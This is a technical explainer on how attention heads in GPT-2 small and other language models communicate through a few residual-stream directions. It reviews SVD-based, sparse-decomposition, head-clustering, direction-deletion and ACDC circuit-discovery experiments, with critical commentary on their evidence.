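A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 directions, but a later head may use only one or two of them. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for such narrow channels in the connections of the IOI circuit.

They first tried the ordinary composition score, but pairs of heads known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs. (In his 2026 census, Wang got clearer results from the same score by comparing each connection only with others of its type and length.) They then used singular value decomposition to split the writer's OV matrix into a sum of 64 terms:

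$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} g_k\, b_k a_k^\top$$

Each term reads from one direction $a_k$, multiplies the result by the gain $g_k$ and writes it along a direction $b_k$, so its output lies on the same line in the residual stream for any text. Merullo and colleagues computed a separate composition score for each term. They number the terms from zero in order of decreasing gain, so 8.6.2 is term 2 of head 8.6.

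In the Q-connections to name mover 9.9, one term from each S-inhibition head scores far higher than the others. The score of term 8.6.2 is five standard deviations above the average for its head. Two terms stand out in the V-connections from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads. No single term stands out in the K-connection from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, possibly because this connection has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens came before, while an S-inhibition head mainly has to indicate a position.

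Merullo and colleagues tested a term by setting its gain to zero in the model's weights. This edit is broader than cutting one connection because it affects every later component that reads the direction $b_k$, but narrower than removing the head because the other 63 terms remain.

An inhibition score measures the effect of the removal. It is the attention that head 9.9 gives to the right name ("Mary") minus the attention it gives to the first occurrence of the wrong name ("John"), so it ranges from −1 to 1. The score averages about 0.7 in the intact model. Removing the highest-scoring term of one S-inhibition head generally lowered it by 7% to 14%, to roughly 0.60 to 0.65, but removing head 7.3's term had little effect.

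These effects are small partly because the other three S-inhibition heads were still sending their signals. In another experiment, Merullo and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring term of each of the four heads and removed the other 252. The inhibition score was still about 0.3, so these four directions carry a large part of the signal. When they instead kept only the term with the largest gain in each head, which is the direction in which the head writes most strongly, the score was 0.04.

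### Turning the signal up and down

Removing a signal can show that it matters, but not what it represents. Merullo and colleagues therefore replaced the whole output of an S-inhibition head with $\alpha b_k$, a vector along the chosen direction, and varied the number $\alpha$, so the head's attention no longer affected its output. They used 200 IOI sentences, half with the right name first and half with the wrong one first.

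Lowering $\alpha$ for term 8.10.1 made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and raising it made the head avoid the second, regardless of which names were in the sentence. The signal therefore encodes relative position, which agrees with the results of Wang and colleagues. Directions from unrelated heads did not give this kind of control.

The signal has opposite signs for the two name orders, so replacing it with zero should only remove the preference for one position, while replacing it with the signal from a sentence with the opposite order should reverse that preference.

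Makelov and colleagues have argued that interventions on a few directions can also activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use. To address this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the signals in the inhibition channel between pairs of nearly identical IOI sentences. The logit difference fell by 97.5%, and the swap changed the answer in 35% of cases. The corresponding figures were −8% and 0% for a baseline from Makelov and colleagues, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a single direction that they optimised for the task.

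The directions found from the weights therefore have nearly as large an effect as a direction found by searching for the largest effect. This makes it more plausible that the model normally uses them, but the size of the effect cannot prove it.

### The Laundry List task

The same channel affects how GPT-2 small recalls items from a list. In the Laundry List task, each prompt lists several objects and then repeats all but one in a different order. For example, after "I will buy a cup, a pear and a pen. First, I will get the pen, the cup and then the", the model should predict "pear". Merullo and colleagues tested lists of 3 to 20 objects, with 250 prompts for each length.

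Accuracy falls as the lists get longer, and the model tends to choose the last object whether or not it is right. Changing the signal from one S-inhibition head made head 9.9 attend mostly to the first or last object. Merullo and colleagues then varied three signals together, leaving out head 7.3 because removing it had the least effect. Different regions of the three-dimensional space of these signals directed attention to different objects. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

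When the researchers set the three signals to suit the position of the right answer, accuracy on lists of three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, which the unmodified model achieves with four. But they chose the signals using the right answer's position, which the model normally has to work out for itself. The gain therefore shows that the channel can control which object the model retrieves, but not that the model could make the same gain without help.

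Merullo and colleagues think the limited capacity of this channel helps explain why long lists are difficult. Models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also get worse as lists grow, though more slowly. The researchers did not establish whether these models use the same mechanism, but they found a similar connection in Pythia 160M, a smaller model, from head 6.6 to head 9.5, mostly through a single term.

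### Finding the signal behind an attention score

Merullo and colleagues split up what a writer sends. A few months later, Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split up what a reader responds to. Applied to the reader's QK matrix, singular value decomposition turns the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ into a sum of 64 terms (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{64}$):

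$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

A term is large only if the stream at $i$ has a strong component along $u_k$ and the stream at $j$ has a strong component along $v_k$. Terms can be positive or negative. Franco and Crovella find the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, treat it as noise, and keep the rest as the signal. If a head had only six terms, with values of 12, 7, 3, 1, −1 and −4, the last four would add up to −1 and count as noise. The remaining 12 and 7 add up to 19, close to the full score of 18.

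In GPT-2 small, the signal usually consists of 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. Previous-token head 4.11 relies mainly on one term and S-inhibition head 8.6 on about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, as expected of a head that detects whether two tokens are identical. The signal also has few terms on ordinary text unrelated to the IOI task.

The small set of terms that accounts for a position's attention score depends on the text as well as the weights. The set is different when a head gives a position little attention.

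To find where a signal comes from, Franco and Crovella measure how much each earlier head wrote along the selected directions. If $w_i$ is an earlier head's output at position $i$ and $S$ is the set of selected terms, its contribution through the query is

$$c = \sum_{k\in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k^\top w_i$$

For the key, they use $v_k$ and the head's output at position $j$. The square root divides the gain equally between the two sides, and they also correct for normalisation. They keep the smallest set of earlier heads that makes up at least 70% of the total contribution, then repeat the process for each head in that set that puts more than half its attention on a single position.

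Using only the selected directions made the known connections much easier to find. With all 64 directions, many earlier heads appeared to feed name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and the known S-inhibition heads did not stand out. With the selected directions, head 8.6 stood out for both name movers, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also stood out for 9.9.

Franco and Crovella traced signals back from the three name movers on 256 IOI sentences. The most frequent connections in the trace link 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known circuit heads that the trace could have reached. The trace also includes head 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds heads 4.11 and 8.6. The method only applies to attention scores, so it covers Q- and K-composition but not V-composition. It also leaves out the MLPs and any signal that lowers an attention score.

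### Removing a signal locally and globally

Franco and Crovella tested these connections by removing only the signal, the part of the writer's output that lies along the selected directions. They did this in two ways:

- A local intervention subtracts the signal from the input of one reader. Everything else the writer sends still reaches that reader, so this removes less than a full cut of the connection.
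- A global intervention subtracts the signal from the writer's output, so every later component loses it.

They also boosted each signal by adding it a second time. As a control, they repeated the interventions with the same number of directions, chosen at random from the reader's other singular directions.

The local changes are very small. The cosine similarity between the original and altered residual stream is generally above 0.999, so the vector turns by less than 3 degrees. Even so, removing almost any of the traced signals tested lowered the logit difference, and boosting them generally raised it. Connections with larger contributions tended to have larger effects.

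The boosting results are useful evidence because random damage would probably lower the logit difference whether the researchers added or subtracted the signal. The control tests whether changes in other directions would have the same effect, but it matches only the number of directions, not the length of the removed vector. The model may write less along the random directions, in which case removing them would have a smaller effect for that reason alone.

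Local and global interventions often had effects of different sizes. Removing a signal globally, from the writer's output, can do more damage because several readers may use it. Yet in some cases, removing it locally, just before one reader, did more. Franco and Crovella think this happens because components between the writer and the reader modify the signal. These components can make up for a signal missing from the writer's output, but they can't restore one removed after them.

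### When removing a signal helps

Franco and Crovella locally removed signals coming into head 9.6, a name mover, at the final word, "to". The more the head's attention score for the right name fell, the more the logit difference rose, and boosting the signals lowered the logit difference. This was unexpected because weakening a name mover's attention to the right name should make the model perform worse.

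Removing the same signals globally lowered the logit difference, as expected. For name mover 10.0, removing signals locally from the keys at the right name also lowered it as expected, in proportion to the attention score.

Franco and Crovella suggest that head 9.6 has a different role from the other name movers. But Wang and colleagues found that its direct effect on the output favours the right name, so later heads may instead be responding to the change in head 9.6 and more than making up for it. For example, the negative name movers might suppress the right name less when head 9.6 copies it less strongly. Repeating the local removal with all later heads held fixed would help decide between these explanations. If the logit difference still rose, the cause would have to be head 9.6's own output or its effect through the MLPs.

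### Later versions of the method

The 2024 method used a rule of thumb to separate signal from noise. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, replaced it with a more exact method that looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, needed for the reading head to attend to a position. If those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended there.

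To answer this, Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the same work, define relative attention. For a head working at position $d$ and attending to position $s$, it is

$$c_{ds} = s_{ds} - \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j\le d,\; j\ne s} s_{dj}$$

The relative attention of position $s$ is its attention score minus the average score of the other positions. If four positions score 5, 2, 1 and 0, the relative attention of the first is 5 − 1 = 4. Unlike the attention weight, relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into contributions from separate directions and components.

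Relative attention is positive whenever a position receives more than an equal share of the attention. For one of four positions to get more than a quarter of the attention, for instance, the exponential of its score must exceed the average exponential of the four scores. That average is never lower than the exponential of the average score, so the position's own score must be above average. Therefore, if removing signals brings the relative attention down to zero, the position receives at most an equal share. This guarantee applies only to the reader's attention. Franco and Crovella used further interventions to test whether the model's answer changes, and found that these signals also affect task performance.

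They also found control signals that direct a head's attention to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that heads tend to attend to when their output wouldn't be useful. Removing such a signal could make an idle head start moving information, so a strong connection could serve to prevent an effect.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) showed that the 2025 method includes many components that the reader's attention does not depend on. One reason is that reducing the relative attention to zero often removes more than necessary. In the example with scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0, the first position receives 93% of the attention. Lowering its score by 3 reduces this to 40% but leaves its relative attention at 1.

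The new method, ACC++, works with the actual attention weight. It treats each combination of one earlier component and one direction as a candidate signal, ranks the candidates using integrated gradients, and removes them one after another until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The table gives the average number of connections in a trace of one IOI sentence.

| Model | 2025 method | ACC++ |
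|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia 160M | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |

The 2026 results support the earlier finding that heads communicate through very few directions, since most of the signals that ACC++ selects use only one. They also extend it to Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Removing sets of these signals often measurably changed IOI performance. But the threshold is still a rule of thumb, and the traces do not show what caused an MLP to send a signal.

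Franco and colleagues also solved a problem that had limited Merullo and colleagues' weight-based analysis. Many newer models rotate their queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the QK matrix appears to change with the distance between tokens. ACC++ applies the equivalent rotation to the residual stream vectors instead, which leaves one fixed QK matrix per head.

Tracing each sentence separately also showed that one connection can carry opposing signals. In GPT-2 small, the traces fell into two groups depending on which name came first. At the word "to", the combined signals into the queries of head 9.9 had a negative cosine similarity between the two groups, meaning they pointed in conflicting, perhaps nearly opposite, directions. This fits what Merullo and colleagues found, that the inhibition signal changes sign with position.

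The new traces also suggest that the route to head 9.9 depends on whether the right name comes first or second. When it comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions passed a test of whether they fit a signal's strongest examples better than random examples.

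### Why similar signals have different effects

The effect of a Q- or K-connection depends on how far it moves the reader's attention and on what the reader copies as a result. For example, a reader might choose between the right name and the wrong name, and change the logit difference by

$$g\,(A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $A$ is the attention to each name and $g$ is the effect of copying from the right name rather than the wrong one. In each row of the table below, the cut removes a signal that raises the right name's attention score by 2 relative to the wrong name's.

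| Reader | Attention to the right name | $g$ | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover with no other signal | 88% → 50% | 3 | −2.28 |
| Name mover with other signals worth 6 | 99.97% → 99.75% | 3 | −0.01 |
| Head that copies the same information from both names | 88% → 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Negative name mover | 88% → 50% | −3 | +2.28 |

The connection is equally strong in all four cases. Adhikari's model is closest to the first, because its second head has no other head to supply the missing signal. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small fall between the first and second, since each one sends only part of the signal that head 9.9 receives. The fourth case shows how removing a signal can help, but it explains the result for head 9.6 only if that head's own output lowers the right name's score. Otherwise, the improvement must come from later components.

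Whole heads can be helpful, harmful or irrelevant too. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) describes a method that sorts the heads of Llama 3 models into these three groups by their effect on a task.

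## What happens when a group of linked heads or a shared direction is removed?

When several heads can do the same work, removing one of them or cutting one connection may change little, so researchers also remove heads in groups. Wang forms a group from the strongest connections in the weights, and in another experiment he deletes two directions of the residual stream that many heads use. Either removal can almost completely stop a model from copying repeated text. But neither experiment cuts only the connections between heads while leaving the heads intact, so the results are indirect evidence about connections.

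### Grouping heads by their strong connections

Wang starts from the 1,051 connections he selected in GPT-2 small. He links two heads if he selected at least one of the three connections between them, and gives the link a weight equal to the number selected. The links have no direction. They join 133 of the 144 heads into one network.

He then looks for communities, groups of heads with more links among themselves than chance would produce. The Louvain algorithm, a standard method for this, moves heads between groups to increase the modularity:

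$$Q = \sum_g \left[\frac{W_g}{W} - \left(\frac{K_g}{2W}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $W$ is the total weight of all links, $W_g$ is the weight of the links inside group $g$, and $K_g$ is the sum of the link weights of every head in the group, so a link inside the group counts twice. The first term is the share of the weight that falls inside the group, and the squared term is the share expected if the links were placed at random. For example, if $K_g/2W$ is 0.2, the group should contain 4% of the weight by chance. If it actually contains 10%, the group adds 0.06 to the modularity.

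The algorithm finds five groups of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers. Their modularity is 0.283, where zero would mean no more links within groups than expected by chance, so the groups still have many links to each other. The algorithm is partly random, and Wang ran it ten times. The five heads that behave most like induction heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10) were in the same group every time, along with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 from the IOI circuit. This group has 30 heads in the run he used for the knockouts.

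### Freezing the 30 heads

The test uses 32 prompts, each made of 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them. The induction gain is the average loss on the original tokens minus the average loss on the copy. GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 nats on the original and 0.21 on the copy, a gain of 12.40. (The loss on the original is higher than the 10.8 nats of a uniform guess because the model predicts ordinary text.) The result of each knockout is the share of this gain it destroys.

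Wang removes a head by fixing the 64 numbers it multiplies by $W_O$ at their average over all prompts and positions. The head then writes the same vector at every position, whatever the text. For comparison, he does the same to five random sets of heads with the same number in each layer.

| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Number | Gain destroyed | Random sets (median) | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
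|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| Rest of the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| Head 4.11 and rest of the group | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

With the whole group frozen, the loss is 12.41 nats on the original and 11.76 on the copy. The gain therefore disappears because the model stops copying, not because the original becomes easier to predict.

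The most informative result comes from freezing the 25 heads that are not among the five induction heads. This destroys 72.9% of the gain, whereas none of the matched random sets destroys more than 3.5%. The grouping therefore finds heads that matter for induction but are missed by a search for induction-like attention. Much of the effect depends on head 4.11 in combination with the others. When it is left out, freezing the remaining 24 heads destroys less of the gain than one of their five random sets, which destroyed 36.1%. The effects are not additive, which is a common sign of redundancy.

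Wang chose this group because it contains the induction heads, and he did not remove the other four groups. So the experiment doesn't show that groups formed this way generally correspond to abilities of the model.

### Weaker comparisons in larger models

Wang repeated the experiment in five other models, in each case knocking out the group that contains most of the model's five strongest induction heads. He also knocked out two kinds of random sets. One kind matched the group's number of heads in each layer, and the other was drawn from heads outside the group in any layer. The table shows the share of the induction gain that each knockout destroys.

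| Model | Heads in group | Five induction heads | Whole group | Random, same layers | Random, outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
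| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(The random result for GPT-2 small differs from the earlier 1.9% because he drew new sets.)

GPT-2 medium gives the clearest replication. In Pythia 160M, freezing the group still does far more damage than freezing the random sets, although the group contains only three of the five induction heads. The other results are harder to interpret. In GPT-2 large, the group includes a quarter of all heads, and freezing it raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. A figure above 100% means the copy has become harder to predict than the original. The loss on the original also rises, from 12.56 to 14.73 nats, so the damage goes well beyond copying. In GPT-Neo, freezing random sets also removes most of the gain, and Wang presents that result as a caveat rather than as evidence.

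In Pythia 2.8B, the group contains more than half of the heads in 17 of the 32 layers. Those layers have too few other heads to fill a layer-matched random set, so 222 of the 443 heads in the layer-matched sets come from the group. Freezing the layer-matched sets destroys 90.5% of the gain. Freezing sets drawn from outside the group destroys 2.9%, even though each contains 443 of the 581 remaining heads. Most heads outside the group are therefore unnecessary for copying. But these sets are distributed differently across the layers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of group membership from the effect of layer.

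### How many connections the group removal disables

Each head in GPT-2 small has 396 possible connections with heads in other layers, three with each of 132 heads. Freezing a head disables all of them, because its output no longer carries a signal or responds to what earlier heads write. Freezing 30 heads disables between 10,575 and 11,880 of the model's 28,512 connections between heads, depending on how many of the 30 share a layer. At most 1,305 of the disabled connections, or about one in eight, run between two heads in the group. Freezing the 30 heads also cuts their routes to the MLPs and the output.

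Strong links could also put heads in the same group even if no signal passes between them. Heads that do similar work may read and write similar directions, and so connect strongly to the same other heads. For instance, induction heads 7.2 and 7.10 are in the same layer, so they cannot affect each other, but the algorithm groups them because they link to the same heads.

A more direct test would keep all 30 heads working, cut only the selected connections between them, and compare the damage with the damage from cutting the same number of unselected connections between the same heads. Wang's experiments do not include this test.

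His test on neurons comes somewhat closer, because it uses the strength of particular connections to decide what to remove. He ranks each neuron $m$ by its composition scores with the five induction heads $h$:

$$s_m = \sum_h \left(C_Q^2 + C_K^2 + C_V^2\right)$$

In GPT-2 small, freezing the top 1,000 of the 36,864 neurons destroys 19.5% of the induction gain, compared with 0.1% for random sets from the same layers. Freezing the top 100 destroys only 0.6%. In Pythia 160M, freezing the top 1,000 destroys 37.1%, compared with 5.1% for random sets, but it also raises the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats. The ranking therefore helps to find neurons that support induction. However, freezing a neuron also cuts its connections to every other component, and the damage may come from those lost connections.

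### Groups of heads that are active together

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, groups heads by their behaviour on the same texts instead of by their weights:

1. For each of 2,000 texts, record the largest attention weight that each head gives to any position, as a measure of how focused the head is.
2. Mark each head as high or low on each text, relative to its own median.
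3. For each head, use logistic regression to predict its marks from those of all the other heads. The coefficients measure how closely two heads go together when the others are taken into account.
4. Cluster heads that have large coefficients with each other, and choose one cluster to test.
5. Set the outputs of its heads to zero, and compare the damage with that from five random sets of the same size.

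Xu uses known types of heads to choose the number of clusters and the cluster to test, so the search is not fully automatic. The experiments use OLMo 1B, Pythia 1B and OLMoE.

| Model | Test | Heads removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Average for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Artificial induction | 5 | 1.85 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 1B | Artificial induction | 25 | 2.69 | 1.47 |
| OLMo 1B | Ordinary text | 10 | 1.44 | −0.12 |
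| Pythia 1B | Ordinary text | 9 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE | Ordinary text used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE | Other ordinary text | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

Xu counts the four results for OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B as successes, one of them weak, but they need some caution. On the artificial test, the intact OLMo model chose the right token only 1% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about how it performs induction. With five random sets, a group of no special importance would do more damage than any of them one time in six. In the test on ordinary text, OLMo's ten heads are all in the first two layers, while the random sets come from the whole model, so some of the difference may reflect the importance of early layers.

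For Pythia on ordinary text, the logit of the right token fell by 3.00 on average, but the loss rose by only 0.05 nats. Xu takes this as a sign that later components partly reconstruct the missing signal, but a simpler explanation is that the logits of competing tokens fell too. The loss is the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits, minus the logit of the right token, so for it to rise by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. A drop shared by all tokens doesn't change the predictions. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that these nine heads matter.

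The five heads in OLMo's artificial test are all in layer 0, so they have no connections with each other. Removing them raises the loss by 1.85 nats, about as much as removing all 16 heads in that layer (1.78 nats). A group of heads can therefore be important as a whole even if its members aren't connected.

In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has 64 small MLPs and sends each token through only some of them. Clustering the heads on all the ordinary texts found no groups that matched known types of heads. Xu then divided the texts into four sets by which MLPs they used, and one set gave a better match than any of ten random divisions. But removing the resulting group improved the model's predictions, and improved them even more on the other texts. So heads can reliably cluster together without being useful for the predictions tested. Xu acknowledges that setting outputs to zero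 is a destructive kind of knockout, and that other replacement values might give a different result.

Xu also removed groups of heads earlier in training. After 512 steps, Pythia 1B's previous-token heads already attended to the previous token 74 times as strongly as to a typical position, but removing them lowered the loss. This may be because the later heads that would use their output had not formed yet, though Xu leaves the cause open.

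### Removing heads in different orders

For its removal test on GSM8K math problems, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* also ranks heads by how their activity is related. The researchers record the length of each head's output vector as a model writes answers to ten of the problems. For each pair of heads, they then estimate how much information the two lengths at one token give about the lengths at the next.

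Some of this information is available only from both heads together, much as whether a light with two switches is on depends on the positions of both. Information that is still available only jointly at the next token counts towards the pair's composition score, which is different from the composition score computed from the weights. Information that each head provides separately, and still does at the next token, counts towards a preservation score. The researchers average each head's scores over all its partners, then subtract the average preservation score from the average composition score.

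They removed heads one after another from Gemma3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, leaving the first and last layers intact. Accuracy fell most when they removed the most composition-oriented heads first and least when they removed the most preservation-oriented heads first, with a random order in between. The ranking therefore gives some information about which heads matter for the task. However, composition-oriented heads are concentrated in the middle layers and preservation-oriented heads in the outer ones. The random order was not matched by layer, so part of the difference may come from which layers the heads were in.

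An earlier study with a similar ranking, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), found that removing the top-ranked heads first changed a model's predictions more than removing heads in random order. It also added random noise to a quarter of the heads and measured performance on competition mathematics problems. Performance fell most when the noise was in the top-ranked quarter and least when it was in heads that mostly share the same information. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) adds that untrained networks lack the concentration in the middle layers, so it must develop during training. These rankings depend on relations between heads, but a high score is not evidence that two heads are connected, because their activity can be closely related when both respond to the same earlier signal.

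One experiment in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* does cut connections, but between whole layers. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the researchers subtract everything that one layer wrote from the input of a later layer $l$, and recompute only that later layer. If $\Delta_l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the stream and $\tilde\Delta_l$ is what it adds after the cut, the disturbance is

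$$D = \frac{\|\Delta_l - \tilde\Delta_l\|}{\|\Delta_l\|}$$

Later layers change more when they lose the output of a middle layer than when they lose the output of an outer layer. Withholding a layer's output from a later layer isolates the direct route between the two, which removing heads can't do. But a layer's output combines all its heads and its MLP, and this measures only how much the later layer changes, not whether the model's answers get worse.

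### Deleting two directions

A signal that many heads use may lie along a few shared directions of the residual stream. To find such directions, Wang scores a direction $v$ of length 1 against each of the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ of every head, and against the model's input and output matrices. The total of the squared scores is

$$\sum_X \frac{\|X^\top v\|^2}{\|X\|_F^2} = v^\top S v, \qquad S = \sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

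where $X$ runs over all these matrices. The perpendicular directions with the highest totals are the leading eigenvectors of $S$. Wang takes the top ten and computes how strongly each one matches information about position and information about tokens. He deletes the two with the highest ratio of position to token information. His reasoning is that induction depends on position, while deleting directions that carry a lot of token information would damage predictions in general.

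For GPT-2, the position information comes from the matrix that adds a vector for each position to the stream. Pythia has no such matrix because it rotates queries and keys instead. Wang therefore runs Pythia on random tokens and averages the stream at each position in the middle layer, so his choice of directions for Pythia depends on activations as well as weights. His reasoning also seems weaker for Pythia because its previous-token heads can use the rotation to find the previous position without position information in the stream.

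With the two directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the deletion replaces the stream $x$ with

$$x - VV^\top x$$

at the input of every layer and before the unembedding. Wang compares his pair with three others: the two directions in which the stream varies most on ordinary text, the two coordinates with the largest typical values, and the two main directions of the position information. The table gives the share of the induction gain that each deletion destroys.

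| Model | Wang's pair | Most variation | Largest coordinates | Main position directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 87.4% | 57.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 88.5% | 71.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 86.6% | −19.0% | 2.0% |
| Pythia 160M | 95.8% | 42.0% | 35.4% | 32.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 85.9% | 78.0% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.5% | 84.5% | 36.5% | 68.1% |

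Deleting two random directions destroys a median of at most 3.0% of the gain over five draws in any of these models. Wang leaves out GPT-Neo, where deleting random pairs destroys 60% to 98%. Choosing directions by position matters. In Pythia 160M, deleting Wang's pair destroys 95.8% of the gain, while deleting the two highest-scoring directions regardless of position destroys only 46%.

### Damage to ordinary predictions

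The same deletions also raise the loss on ordinary text, which weakens the claim that the two directions are specific to induction. The table gives the rise in nats.

| Model | Wang's pair | Most variation | Largest coordinates | Main position directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.6 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
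| Pythia 160M | 8.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 9.3 |

A rise of 1.6 nats divides the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token by about 5. The rises of 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models divide it by roughly 3,000 to 16,000. A model with that much damage would probably fail at almost any task, so the loss of copying is weak evidence that the deleted directions have a special role in copying. In all three Pythia models, deleting Wang's pair damages ordinary predictions more than deleting the two directions with the most variation. In Pythia 2.8B, deleting the main position directions destroys slightly more of the gain with less damage to ordinary predictions.

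The case for Wang's pair is stronger in the GPT-2 models, where deleting the directions with the most variation destroys a similar share of the gain but raises the loss on ordinary text two to five times as much as deleting his pair. In GPT-2 small, deleting the pair raises the loss on the random tokens only from 12.56 to 12.84 nats, but raises the loss on their copy from 0.25 to 11.89. Even so, it raises the loss on ordinary text about three times as much as freezing the 30-head group, which destroys slightly more of the gain. The two directions must therefore carry information that the model uses for more than copying.

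Some of the damage may also come from the deletion method. Freezing a head keeps its average output, but deleting a direction sets all values along it to zero, which removes their average too. Replacing those values with their average over all positions would still remove the position information and might do less harm.

Deleting the two directions weakens every connection between heads that uses them. It also weakens the routes from the input matrices and MLPs to the heads, so the damage could begin before any head has sent a signal to another. In GPT-2, for instance, previous-token head 4.11 may need position information that comes straight from the input. A narrower experiment could delete the two directions only from what head 4.11 sends to the keys of the induction heads. If the model could still copy, the damage from the full deletion would have to come from other routes.

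## How few connections are enough for one task?

Cutting one connection shows what the model loses while everything else still works. Researchers who look for circuits turn the experiment round. They choose a set of connections to keep, knock out all the others and check whether the model can still do a particular task. For simple tasks in GPT-2 small, a few percent of the connections can be enough. (The total here is about 32,500, including the MLPs, the input and the output.)

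### Removing connections one by one

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, through a long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the removal of connections with an algorithm called ACDC. It needs a set of prompts for the task, a matching set of altered prompts in which the task is absent, and a threshold $\tau$:

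1. Run the model on the altered prompts and store what every component writes.
2. Start with the full graph of connections. Begin at the output and work back towards the input, one reader at a time.
3. For each connection into the current reader, replace the writer's signal with its signal from the altered prompt.
4. Measure how far the predictions now lie from those of the intact model. If the distance has grown by less than $\tau$, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise restore it.

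With $G$ for the intact model, $H$ for the graph so far and $H'$ for the graph without the candidate connection, ACDC removes the connection if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

ACDC runs each test on the graph left by earlier removals, so it can respond to redundancy. If two heads supply the same signal, removing the first does no damage, and ACDC drops it. Removing the second then does a lot of damage, so ACDC keeps it. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model where an MLP responds if either of two heads is active, and the resulting circuit contained only one of the heads. Testing them in the opposite order would have kept the other, and neither circuit would show that a substitute existed.

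On Greater-Than, the task of completing a span of years, one ACDC run kept 68 of about 32,000 connections (0.2%), all of them part of a circuit that other researchers had already worked out by hand. On the IOI task, one run kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. With a lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 connections (1.3%). These included connections of the negative name movers, which were absent from the smaller circuit, but also connections of heads that the original study had not found.

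How much performance survives depends on how many connections the researcher keeps. The clearest figures come from a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs, tested on predicting the next argument name in the description of a Python function.

| Circuit | Connections | Share kept | KL divergence from the model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1,377 | 100% | 0 | 0.48 |
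| ACDC, low threshold | 258 | 18.7% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, maximising logit difference | 98 | 7.1% | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Circuit proposed by hand | 37 | 2.7% | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, high threshold | 34 | 2.5% | 1.2 | −1.7 |

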